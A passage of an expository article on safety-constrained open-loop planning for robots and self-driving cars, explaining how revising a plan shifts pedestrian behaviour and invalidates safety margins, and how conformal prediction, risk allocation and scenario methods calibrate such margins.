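# Safety-constrained open-loop planning when the control policy changes

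## What an open-loop plan is and why changing it can undo a safety test

In control theory, an open-loop plan is a sequence of actions chosen before a run starts and carried out without using any observations made during the run. For example, a heating timer runs the boiler from six to eight every morning, however warm the house is. A thermostat instead follows a feedback policy, a rule that picks each action based on the current state. It turns the heating up when the measured temperature falls below the target.

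Engineers can test an open-loop plan for safety by running it many times and counting the runs that go wrong, but the count applies only to the plan they ran. If people, vehicles or other robots share the space, they react to what the machine does, so a different plan can cause behaviour that no earlier run contained. Anyone who wants to improve a tested plan, for instance to make a delivery robot faster, has to ask how much of the old evidence still holds. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025) formulated this question as a precise mathematical problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, using a car and a pedestrian as their example.

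### Plans with feedback and without

The *state* of a system is whatever one has to know now in order to predict what comes next. For a car in an empty car park, position and velocity might do. An *action* is something the controller can set, such as the throttle or the steering angle, and the *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and action into the next state. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on machines that sense and act in the physical world, writes the rule as

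x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)) + w(t)

where x(t) is the state at step t, u(t) is the action and w(t) is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A run lasts for a set number of steps T, the *horizon*. An open-loop plan over that horizon is simply the list u(0), u(1), …, u(T−1). A feedback policy is a function that takes in x(t) and returns u(t), so nobody can write out its actions until the run has happened. The word *policy* covers both: it means whatever determines the agent's actions, and for an open-loop planner it is the list itself.

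One machine can use open-loop and closed-loop control at once. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model helicopter that flew acrobatic routines. The system planned the desired path before the flight and never revised it, so that layer was open-loop, while a lower-level controller chose the control inputs from observations of the helicopter.

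Working without feedback makes sense, according to *Physical AI*, when the machine and its surroundings behave the same way each time, when no feedback is available, or when a manoeuvre ends before a sensor reading could reach the motors. An open-loop controller cannot correct an error that appears after the start, so the planner has to leave a margin for such errors in advance.

In some systems that room stays the same size whatever the plan. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) analyzes a linear system in which random disturbances simply add to the state. In that system, the choice of action sequence changes the average path but not how widely the actual states scatter around it, so a measurement of the scatter under one plan applies to any other. The measurement can't be reliably reused when the scatter,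 or the direction in which the actual states depart from the forecast, depends on the plan.

### A car and a pedestrian

A self-driving car has to reach a point on the far side of an open area. A pedestrian is walking across its way, and steps aside as the car comes near. The car is the *ego agent*, the one whose actions someone is planning. Nobody controls the pedestrian. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the pair with two coupled equations:

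x(t+1) = f_X(x(t), u(t))

for the car and, for the pedestrian, whose next state depends on what the car does as well as on her own position,

y(t+1) = f_Y(y(t), x(t), u(t), ν(t))

Here x is the state of the car, u is its action and y is the state of the pedestrian. The car's equation has no random term, so the action list fixes the car's entire path before the run begins. All the uncertainty is in the pedestrian's equation, where ν stands for her intentions, which vary from run to run. The whole difficulty arises because this equation also contains x and u. Without them, the pedestrian would still be hard to predict, but the car would not affect her.

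In their simulation, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and the horizon is 50 steps, so a plan is a list of 50 velocities covering five seconds. Without the car's influence, the pedestrian walks in a straight line at 0.5 metres per second, with a little random wobble. The car adds a push directed away from itself, with a speed of 1/(d² + 1) metres per second at a distance of d metres. The push is 0.1 metres per second at 3 metres, 0.2 at 2 metres and 0.5 at 1 metre. The planner's formula for forecasting her path includes the straight walk but deliberately omits the push, because a real planner would not know it either.

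Safety needs a definition that covers a whole run. The *safety function* H takes both complete trajectories and returns one number, which is zero or less exactly when the run was safe:

H = required gap − smallest distance between car and pedestrian during the run

The simulation requires a gap of 0.8 metres, so a run whose closest approach is 1.1 metres scores −0.3 and is safe. A run whose closest approach is 0.6 metres scores +0.2 and is unsafe, even if the two were far apart for the other 49 steps. Because ν is random, no plan can guarantee a safe result every time, so the planner uses a chance constraint, which requires a run to be safe with at least a stated probability, written 1 − α. In the simulation α is 0.1, so each run must have at least a 90% chance of being safe.

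Real pedestrians do respond to approaching vehicles, though not always by stepping away. According to the studies that *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reviews, people often read a lower approach speed as a sign that the driver is giving way, and they are more willing to start crossing when a vehicle stops further back. A car that slows down may therefore lead someone to step into the road. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers make 20 crossings each in front of a small self-driving vehicle. The cumulative probability that a walker had given way rose from about zero at 4 metres from the collision point to almost one close to it. The setting was artificial, since the vehicle was held to 0.2 metres per second and the walkers took tiny steps. Some walkers' behaviour also depended on what they knew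 about how the vehicle would respond. The experimenters made three emergency stops, and the walkers involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the person with the stop switch and would have been less aggressive if there had been no switch.

Knowing that f_Y contains the car still leaves most of f_Y unknown. In *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset*, Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026) tried to predict, second by second, whether each of 137 pedestrians crossing in front of automated vehicles in Singapore and Boston would speed up or slow down. Pedestrians were more likely to slow down when the closing speed was higher, and more likely to speed up when the vehicle grew quickly in their field of view. The model was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "slow down" would have been right 52% of the time on the same data.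 A planner that relied on such a model to predict every reaction would often be wrong, which is why engineers fall back on trial runs.

### How a revision undoes the test

Trial runs are grouped into *episodes*. In each episode, the engineers keep the policy fixed, run it many times from the same start, and record what the pedestrian does. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use 1,000 runs per episode in the car simulation. The engineers may then revise the policy before the next episode.

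Suppose that the plan in the current episode is a timid one, and follow the numbers through one revision, leaving the random wobble aside.

1. The car stays at least 3 metres from the pedestrian throughout. The push never exceeds 0.1 metres per second, so over five seconds she ends up at most 0.5 metres from where the forecast put her.
2. The engineers adopt 0.5 metres as their safety margin. (Choosing a margin from trial runs is called calibration.) Adding the required gap of 0.8 metres, they tell the planner to keep the car at least 1.3 metres from her predicted position at every step.
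3. Since 1.3 metres is far less than 3, the planner finds a more direct route that passes much closer to her.
4. The closer car pushes harder. If it spends three seconds within 2 metres of her, always on the same side, the push alone moves her at least 0.6 metres off the forecast, and the margin of 0.5 metres is now false.
5. The engineers could measure again under the new plan and get a larger margin. But a larger margin makes the planner choose yet another route, and the new measurement then describes a plan that is no longer in use.

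The plan depends on the margin, the margin depends on how the pedestrian behaves, and her behaviour depends on the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The *policy-induced shift* is the change in her behaviour caused by changing the plan. More data from the old plan does not correct for this shift. A million runs at 3 metres would estimate the figure of 0.5 metres very precisely, but it would still be wrong for a car at 1.3 metres.

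This pedestrian moves away from the car, so the failed forecast may leave a wider gap than the planner expected. *Learning When to Adapt* (Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect for robots in crowds, where a person who makes way departs from the forecast and creates free space. A false margin therefore doesn't always lead to a collision, but the argument for safety no longer holds, and whether the runs stay safe depends on how people happen to react. If someone takes a slowing car as an invitation to cross, that person will be closer to the car than the planner forecast.

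A policy change can turn a system that was safe in every test run into one that fails in every run. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a feedback controller and no pedestrian. The state is a single number that starts between 0 and 1 and must never fall below zero. In the engineers' model, a positive action raises the number, but in reality it lowers it. The tested policy applies a constant negative action, so the number climbs and every run is safe. From these runs, the engineers measure the error in the model's predicted rate of change and take the level that covers 90% of runs, which is about 1.34 with the example's settings. They then build a new controller that allows for an error of that size. This allowance makes the controller apply a strong positive action, which would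 be safe if the model were right. Instead, the number drops below zero in every run, and the model's error exceeds the margin every time. The example is deliberately extreme, since few models have the sign of an action backwards, but it rules out any general claim that a margin measured under a safe policy will keep the next policy safe. It also shows that feedback does not remove the circular dependence between the policy and the margin.

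Companies make such revisions to vehicles already on the road. Waymo's early robotaxis always let the other driver go first at a four-way stop. KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) reported that the company then deliberately made its cars more "confidently assertive", on the grounds that passive cars can disrupt traffic. As a result, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), a car may start rolling at a crosswalk when the pedestrian has nearly cleared the road. Waymo's cars use feedback, so this is not open-loop planning, but it raises the same difficulty with evidence, because the earlier records show how people behave around deferential cars.

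### Other causes of change, and the aims of a revision

A safety margin can also go out of date while the policy stays the same, such as when schools let out, it starts to rain, or the robot moves to a city where people cross the street differently. In one of the crowds that Santjoko and colleagues simulated, each pedestrian had a 5% chance at every time step of switching between making way for the robot and ignoring it, whatever the robot did. Their software classified pedestrians correctly 77% of the time in that crowd, compared with 84% to 90% in crowds where pedestrians didn't switch.

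Replacing the prediction model also changes the margin, because the margin measures how far the model's forecasts are from what actually happens. This is the easiest change to correct for. As long as the policy stays the same, engineers can run the new model on recordings it was not trained on and recalculate the errors. If the policy changes, recordings of the old plan don't show how the pedestrian would react to the new one.

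*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control (2026)* presents another planner that sets its margin from earlier data, and it lists any such shift during deployment as a limitation, whatever the cause. The policy-induced shift differs from the others because the engineers cause it themselves, so they know when it will happen and can decide how much to change the plan. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues isolate this shift by keeping the prediction model fixed and assuming that how the pedestrian reacts, the function f_Y, stays the same from one episode to the next.

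They also assume that the very first plan is already safe, which in practice usually means a plan with a very generous margin. From there they want every revision to serve three aims. Numbering the episodes j = 0, 1, 2, …, the safety aim is that

P(H ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α in every episode j.

The words "every episode" are important because the trial runs may involve real people. A guarantee that began only after the last revision would not protect people in the earlier trials.

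The next aim is for the cost J to fall, or at least not rise, so that J(j+1) ≤ J(j). In the car simulation, J is the squared distance between the car's final position and its goal, plus a small penalty for speed. Without this aim the problem would be trivial, because a car could meet the safety requirement by staying far away from everyone, even if it never reached its goal. Soni and Fox describe a similar problem with robots that always stop for people. Pedestrians quickly learn to walk in front of them, until the robots hardly move.

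Finally, the margin should settle, so that it changes little from one episode to the next. If it keeps jumping, the plan changes substantially each episode, and the engineers are always relying on evidence about a different plan from the one they are driving. Safety and lower cost conflict at each revision, because the lower-cost route usually passes closer to the pedestrian, and passing closer changes her behaviour.

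## Writing a plan that runs without feedback and meets a safety constraint

Before writing an open-loop plan, an engineer has to find out whether the task can be done without feedback. That depends mainly on whether a small error caused by a disturbance shrinks or grows on its own over time.

### How disturbances grow when nothing corrects them

Consider a system whose state is a single number:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

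The number a is fixed, u(t) is the planned action and w(t) is a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.05, independent from step to step. The starting state is known exactly. The disturbance from step 0 enters x(1) at full size, and every later step multiplies it by a. After T steps, the actual state therefore differs from the planned one by

w(T−1) + a·w(T−2) + a²·w(T−3) + … + a^(T−1)·w(0)

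The variances of independent disturbances add up, so the standard deviation of the final state is

0.05 × √(1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(T−1)))

As in the linear system described earlier, the actions do not affect the spread. It depends only on a and on the length of the run:

| a | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
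| 1.1 | 0.26 | 1.18 | 12.8 |

With a = 0.9, old disturbances fade as fast as new ones arrive, so the spread soon stops growing. With a = 1, each disturbance keeps its original size, and the spread grows with the square root of the number of steps. With a = 1.1, the first disturbance has grown more than a hundredfold by step 50.

A controller that measures the state exactly can set u(t) to the target minus a·x(t). This cancels everything except the newest disturbance, so the spread stays at 0.05 whatever a is. Feedback cuts the final spread by just over half when a = 0.9, and by a factor of about 256 when a = 1.1. An engineer might well save the cost of the sensor when a = 0.9 and accept a slightly larger margin. When a = 1.1, a 50-step open-loop plan is useless, although a ten-step plan still ends with less spread than the a = 1 system has after 50 steps.

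### Learning an action list by trial and error

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, tested how far open-loop plans can go on harder systems. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial runs and rewards, normally produces a feedback policy. Their algorithms learn a fixed list of actions instead. Each round starts by running the current list and recording the states. The algorithm then works backwards from the last step and computes λ(t), the amount by which a small change in the state at step t would change the total future reward:

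λ(t) = ∂r/∂x + A(t)·λ(t+1)

Here r is the reward at step t and A(t) is an estimate of how the next state responds to the current one. With B(t) as the corresponding estimate for the action, the algorithm then nudges every action in the direction that raises the reward:

u(t) ← u(t) + η·(∂r/∂u + B(t)·λ(t+1))

where η is a small step size. The equations come from Pontryagin's principle, a classical result on optimal open-loop control.

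One of their tasks was to swing up a pendulum hanging from a cart, using 100 pushes within one second, so that it ended upright and at rest. The learned list solved this task, which had no disturbances. The method tolerated considerable errors in the model when the researchers ran each list on the true system and used the model only for A and B. When they computed the trial runs inside the model instead, the resulting plan worked reliably only if the model was exact.

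After the swing-up, an open-loop controller can't keep the same pendulum upright, except with a technique called vibrational control. A half-metre pendulum on a fixed pivot that starts 0.1 degrees from vertical leans about 4 degrees after one second. The swing-up ends before such errors matter much, but balancing goes on indefinitely.

The other tasks used two simulated walking robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, over 100 steps with a slightly different starting position each time. The fixed lists of actions earned about as much reward as soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns a feedback policy and can adapt to each start. Lists of 200 and 300 actions also worked. Eberhard and colleagues attribute this to both robots being stable along the paths they followed, which corresponds to the case a < 1. They say that open-loop controllers fail over all but short horizons when they face random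 disturbances or opponents. A pedestrian who reacts to the car is more like an opponent than like these robots.

### Robots that act in short open-loop chunks

Many current robot arms use a compromise between open-loop and closed-loop control. Their controllers are vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a *chunk*, a list of the next actions. The robot carries out part of the chunk without using new images, then computes another, so each chunk is a short open-loop plan. One such model, π0, trains on chunks of 50 actions and executes 16 or 25 of them, according to *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

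The success rate usually rises and then falls as the number of executed actions grows, a pattern that *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) reports across all the tasks it covers. The fall is what we would expect from the scalar example, but the rise is surprising because fresher information should not make a robot perform worse.

Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, traced the rise to missing memory. These models learn by imitating people, who pause and commit to one of several ways of doing a task. A controller that receives only the last two images has no record of how long it has paused or which way it chose. If it replans at every step, it may switch back and forth until time runs out. A longer chunk prevents this by making it carry out more of one plan before replanning. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with scripted ones,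 in which each action depended only on what the controller could observe, the best chunk length was one action in all four simulated tasks.

They then gave the controller a longer history of images and tested it on two real tasks for a two-armed robot: tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a bag barely larger than the slip. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

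| Images in memory | Pill, 2 actions per chunk | Pill, 4 actions | Pill, 8 actions | Slip, 2 actions | Slip, 4 actions | Slip, 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% | 60% | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 | 75% | 70% | 60% | 75% | 65% | 65% |

With two images, the longest chunks did best, but with eight, the shortest did best and beat every short-memory setting. Twenty trials leave wide error margins (the 95% interval around a rate of 75% runs from 53% to 89%), but the same reversal appeared in the simulated tasks. The popularity of long chunks is therefore weak evidence that robots can do without feedback. In these experiments, a controller with enough memory did better when it used new images more often, even though nothing else in the scene moved on its own.

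Acting on old information does more harm when objects move. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to pick a red cube off a conveyor belt moving at up to 5 centimetres per second. A chunk of ten actions at 20 per second takes half a second, and at the belt's top speed the cube travels 2.5 centimetres in that time. With chunks of ten actions, the arm succeeded in 20% of trials when it stopped after each chunk to compute the next, and in 60% to 75% with methods that computed the next chunk during the motion. Increasing the rate to 30 actions per second raised the best method's success at the belt's top speed from 13% to 93%, with 15 trials per setting.

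Shorter chunks did not always help here either. One version of the controller barely moved during the first few actions of each chunk, so with very short chunks it only repeated this slow start. It did best with 15 actions per chunk, while a version with less training did best with five.

Errors are also uneven within a chunk. *When to Switch* (Yu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that they spike where the robot switches from one part of a task to another, such as from approaching an object to grasping it, and that the spikes are larger in longer chunks. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that ends a chunk early where the planned motion slows down. On real robots, it raised the success rate from 50.7% to 70.4% compared with executing full chunks.

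All these figures are counts of completed tasks and put no bound on how often a run harms someone. A planner working near people has to include such a bound in the problem it solves.

### The chance-constrained problem

For the car and the pedestrian, the planner would ideally solve the following problem:

minimise J over the action list u(0), …, u(T−1)

subject to x(t+1) = f_X(x(t), u(t)) at every step, and P(H ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

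Here J is the cost and H the safety function, as before. The difficulty is in the chance constraint.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call this ideal problem "generally intractable". The planner normally knows neither the pedestrian's equation f_Y nor the distribution of her intentions. Even with both, computing the probability would mean integrating over all the paths she might take, and a path of 50 steps in two dimensions has 100 coordinates. Simulation can replace the integral, but it is slow. Estimating a failure rate of 10% to within one percentage point (with 95% confidence) takes about 3,500 runs. A search may go through thousands of candidate plans, and each needs its own runs because the pedestrian reacts to the car.

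Planners usually replace the exact chance constraint with a simpler condition that implies or approximates it. An alternative is to drop the probability and require safety against everything the pedestrian could do, but such plans tend to be far too cautious.

### Splitting the risk over the steps

A run is unsafe if it is unsafe at one or more steps, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the probabilities for the single steps:

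P(unsafe at some step) ≤ P(unsafe at step 1) + … + P(unsafe at step T)

If the planner gives each step its own risk allowance and the allowances add up to α, the whole run meets the chance constraint. This replaces a hard constraint on the complete path with T easier constraints, one for each step. Lars Blackmore, Masahiro Ono and Brian Williams developed this approach, called risk allocation, to plan vehicle paths around obstacles.

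The required safety margin depends considerably on how the planner divides the allowance. Suppose the scalar system with a = 1 must stay below some limit, its disturbances follow a normal distribution, and α is 0.1. An equal split over 50 steps gives each step a risk of 0.002, so the planned state must stay 2.88 standard deviations below the limit, which is 1.02 at step 50. If the plan only comes near the limit in its last five steps, the planner can give almost the whole allowance to those five, which gives each a risk of about 0.02. The margin at step 50 then shrinks to 2.05 standard deviations, or 0.73.

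Even a good split is conservative, because failures at neighbouring steps usually occur in the same runs. A car that is too close to someone at step 30 is probably still too close at step 31, and the sum counts that run twice. The method also requires the probability of failure at each step, which depends on the distribution of the errors, and nobody can supply that distribution for a pedestrian whose reactions are unknown.

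### Planning against sampled scenarios

Another approach is to draw a few hundred random examples of what might happen, called *scenarios*, and look for a plan that is safe in all of them. This replaces the probability constraint with a finite list of ordinary constraints, which is often too strict.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, address this problem for robots that infer forbidden regions from demonstrations. Many sets of forbidden regions can explain the same demonstrations. In a cluttered home, usually no path avoids the regions in every set, and planners that sample possible regions and enforce them all can also fail to find a plan. Chou and colleagues instead require the open-loop plan to be safe with a stated probability, given the uncertainty that remains after the demonstrations. Their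 robot then carries out the plan and replans when it senses something new about the constraints.

Leaving out the worst scenarios would also relax the problem, but the planner would have to choose which ones, and there are about 10³³ ways to drop 20 out of 400. Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues avoid this choice in *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems from Input-Output Data* (2026) by penalising the average of the worst cases. They tested the method on a simulated vertical farm, which grows tomatoes indoors in stacked layers.

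The farm operator sets the temperature, water supply, light and carbon dioxide level for each day. Harvest is on day 100, and the crop must yield at least 8 kilograms per square metre, which requires 11.8 kilograms of plant matter above ground. The operator accepts a 5% risk of falling short. Six parameters of the plants' growth are uncertain, and cameras measure only the plant mass, with noise. After 75 days of measurements, the method plans the remaining 25 days in one go:

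1. It generates possible crops that fit both the measurements and prior knowledge about such plants. Each scenario consists of one possible crop in its current condition, together with random disturbances for the coming days.
2. It uses 400 scenarios to choose a plan that minimises (1 − ω) × (average cost) + ω × (average shortfall in the worst 5% of scenarios). The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives a more cautious plan. The shortfall is negative when the crop exceeds the target, so if even the worst 5% meet the target on average, the chance of missing it is at most 5%.
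3. It tests the plan on 5,000 new scenarios that played no part in choosing it, and counts the failures.
4. If the count is too high, it raises ω and tries again, with at most eight attempts. If the plan is much safer than necessary, it may lower ω to save money.

The count gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure. With V failures in K test scenarios, the bound δ is the solution of

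Σ (from i = 0 to V) C(K, i)·δ^i·(1 − δ)^(K−i) = β

where C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of K. In words, if the true failure probability were δ, a count of V or lower would occur only with probability β. The researchers wanted 99.9% confidence over all eight attempts, so they divided the remaining 0.1% equally among them, by the same summing argument as in risk allocation. With these settings, a plan passes if it fails in no more than about 195 of the 5,000 scenarios, or 3.9%.

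Lefringhausen and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for 200 simulated crops. The method certified a plan in 155 runs, with a median bound of 4.0% on the probability of missing the target, and none of those plans missed it. If every plan had carried a 4% risk, about six would have missed, so the plans seem to have been safer than their bounds guaranteed.

In the other 45 runs, the method certified no plan, even at its most cautious setting. In eight of them, a comparison planner that knew the true crop and all future disturbances could not find a plan either. For the remaining 37, the researchers suspect too much was still uncertain on day 75. An operator who gets no certificate finds out before acting, and can lower the target or agree to a higher risk.

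Two other planners show why the method needs both the measurements and an allowance for uncertainty. One used the same measurements but treated its best estimate of the crop as exact. It found a plan in 191 runs, and 119 of those plans (62%) missed the target. The other allowed for uncertainty but ignored the measurements, and it could not certify any plan.

Without feedback, the certified plans cost a median of 24% more than the all-knowing planner's, because they had to work for every plausible crop. Updating the plan every five days with new measurements reduced the extra cost to 14%, again with no missed targets. With these updates, the guarantee covers each new plan separately. To cover all five planning rounds jointly, the operator would have to divide the risk among them, for instance 1% each.

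The researchers drew the true crops from the same prior distribution that the planner used, which favoured the method. The experiment therefore does not show what happens when the prior or the growth model is wrong.

A crop reacts to the plan, just as a pedestrian reacts to a car. The farm planner can account for this because each scenario in its model specifies how a particular plant responds to light and warmth, so the computer can rerun the scenario under any new plan. Doing the same for a pedestrian would require an equally trustworthy model of her reactions, and the crossing model by Al-Haideri and Farooq is far less trustworthy.

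### Keeping clear of a tube

The remaining approach does not need a model of her reactions in order to write the constraint. It starts from a forecast of the pedestrian's path, with ŷ(t) as her predicted position at step t, and a radius r. The *tube* is the set of all paths that stay within r of the forecast at every step. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues replace the chance constraint with the requirement that the plan be safe for every path in the tube:

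H(x, ζ) ≤ 0 for every path ζ in the tube

If the pedestrian's real path lies in the tube with probability at least 1 − α, the run is safe with at least that probability. The actual probability may be higher, because a pedestrian who leaves the tube does not necessarily come near the car.

The tube contains infinitely many paths, but the requirement comes down to one inequality per step. Let d_min be the required gap between car and pedestrian. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance from the car to her predicted position cannot exceed the distance via her real position:

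‖x(t) − ŷ(t)‖ ≤ ‖x(t) − y(t)‖ + ‖y(t) − ŷ(t)‖

The last term is at most r as long as she is in the tube. Moving it to the other side gives

‖x(t) − y(t)‖ ≥ ‖x(t) − ŷ(t)‖ − r

So if the planner keeps the car at least d_min + r from her *predicted* position, the car is at least d_min from her real one. A smaller margin would not guarantee this, because if the car came closer than d_min + r at some step, the tube would contain a path on which she had moved a distance r straight towards the car (or all the way to it, if it was nearer than that), leaving a gap of less than d_min.

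If the required gap is 0.8 metres and the radius is 0.78 metres, the car must keep at least 0.8 + 0.78 = 1.58 metres from her predicted position at every step. If the car is exactly 1.58 metres from that position and she has strayed 0.78 metres towards it, the gap is 0.80 metres and the run is still safe. If she has strayed the same distance at right angles to the line between her predicted position and the car, the gap is about 1.76 metres. The constraint allows for the worst direction because the direction she will stray is unknown when the plan is made.

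The planner can now treat the problem as ordinary path planning around a moving disc, with no probabilities left in it. It does not have to divide the risk among the steps, because coverage refers to the whole run and a single radius protects all 50 steps. However, the planner applies the same margin at every step, although forecasts are usually much better early on. In the scalar example with a = 1, the spread after one step is 0.05, a seventh of its size after 50 steps.

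A larger radius quickly reduces the available space. With no margin for prediction errors, the forbidden disc around the pedestrian would cover 2.0 square metres. A radius of 0.78 metres increases this to 7.8 square metres. In a running example, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues begin with a deliberately generous radius of 2 metres, which would close off 24.6 square metres with the same required gap. A disc of that size may leave no route on a narrow path, so engineers want the smallest radius that trial runs can justify.

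## Measuring the safety margin from trial runs

Engineers can find such a radius with *split conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a list of past prediction errors into a margin for the next prediction. It works with any forecast, good or bad, and requires no model of how the pedestrian moves. But the next run must be the same kind of event as the runs that produced the past errors.

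### From a list of runs to a radius

The forecast must not change once the trial runs begin. If engineers learn it from data, they use one part of the data for learning and a separate part for measuring the errors, which is the "split" in the name. They then keep the plan fixed and do the following:

1. Run the plan n times and record the pedestrian's path each time.
2. Give each run a *score*, the largest distance at any step between where the forecast put her and where she was: s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖.
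3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the score at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the radius r. The brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose that 19 runs give these scores in metres: 0.18, 0.21, 0.22, 0.24, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.35, 0.36, 0.38, 0.41, 0.43, 0.46, 0.52 and 0.71. With α = 0.1, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is the 18th smallest score, 0.52 metres.

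The proof that this radius works takes only a few lines. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, describe it as the standard argument. Imagine that the next run has already happened, which makes n + 1 scores. The scores are *exchangeable* if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, so that the order carries no information. Independent runs of one plan under the same conditions have this property. The newest score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the sorted list. It is no larger than r if it takes one of the lowest k places, and the probability of that is

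k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In the example, the new score exceeds 0.52 metres only if it takes one of the top two places out of 20, which happens 10% of the time. (Ties between scores can only help.)

The radius is valid even if the forecast is poor, though a poor forecast produces large scores and therefore a large radius. A finite radius requires enough runs. With α = 0.1 and fewer than nine runs, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, so the only valid radius is infinite.

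### Why the score takes the maximum over time

The steps within a run are not exchangeable, because the error at step 30 is usually close to the error at step 29 and larger than the error at step 1. The method has to treat each run as one observation, so 1,000 runs of 50 steps provide 1,000 scores, not 50,000. The errors of robots on the same mission also depend on each other. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) therefore reduce each mission to one score per type of robot when they calibrate margins for robot teams in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*. With three robots of a type on each mission, 500 missions provide 500 observations of that type.

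Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) first used this method to plan safe paths around moving people, in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. They proved that an open-loop plan is safe with the required probability if it stays at least a conformal radius from the forecast at every step. But they calculated a separate radius for each step and divided the permitted risk equally among the steps, which has the drawbacks already described for risk allocation. In one test, a robot had to pass three simulated pedestrians in 20 steps, and the radii had to hold for the whole run with 95% probability. The radii held in 498 of 500 runs (99.6%), so they were wider than necessary.

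Splitting the risk across steps also requires more data. For a 50-step plan with α = 0.1, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.002, and estimating such a rare error takes at least 499 runs. Nine runs are enough when the score is the largest error in each run. The risk then doesn't need to be split, because if the largest error in a run is within r, every error in that run is too.

In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on simulated pedestrians over 20 steps, again with a target of 95%. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the radii based on a maximum covered 95.6% of new runs, while the radii from risk splitting covered 99.5% with much larger regions. The gain from using a maximum was smaller for forecasts of a fighter jet's altitude. Cleaveland and colleagues suspect this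 is because the pedestrian forecasts had more very large errors, and risk splitting sets the radii by the rarest errors.

A plain maximum still gives the early steps the wide margin that only the late ones need. Cleaveland and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the error at each step t by a weight w(t) before taking the maximum. If C is the calibrated value of this weighted score, the radius at step t is C/w(t), so a large weight on an early step gives it a small radius. They chose the weights with 50 of the runs and calibrated C with the other 596. Using the same runs for both would tailor the score to the calibration runs, and a new run would no longer be exchangeable with them. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the unweighted maximum, so their radius is the same at every step of the plan.

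### A guarantee for the data in hand

The 90% in the proof is an average over both which runs happened to be in the calibration set and what the pedestrian does next. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that this average is the relevant figure only if engineers collect a fresh calibration set before every new run. Engineers normally collect one set and use it for many runs. If that set happened to contain unusually predictable pedestrians, the radius is too small in every one of those runs.

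If the scores have a continuous distribution, the coverage achieved by the score at rank k varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 19 runs and rank 18, one calibration set in 20 gives a radius that covers fewer than about 77% of new runs. With 1,000 runs and rank 901, that figure rises to about 88%. Coverage varies much less with the larger set, but nearly half of all calibration sets still give coverage below 90%.

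A stronger guarantee puts the two kinds of luck in separate probabilities:

P_cal{ P(new score ≤ r) ≥ 1 − α } ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over new runs with the calibration set fixed, and the outer probability, P_cal, is over draws of the calibration set. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the engineer can be 95% confident that the computed radius covers at least 90% of new runs. This guarantee requires the runs to be independent and identically distributed, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

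To achieve it, the engineer takes a higher rank. Let q be the distance that 90% of new scores stay within. The radius is too small only if it is below q, and for that at least k of the n calibration scores have to be below q. The number of scores below q behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − α, so

P(radius too small) ≤ P(Bin(n, 1 − α) ≥ k)

where Bin(n, 1 − α) stands for that number of heads. The exact binomial rule is to choose the smallest k for which the right-hand side is at most δ.

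A simpler but cruder rule uses Hoeffding's inequality, according to which the share of heads exceeds its expected value by ε or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). The engineer therefore replaces α by

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

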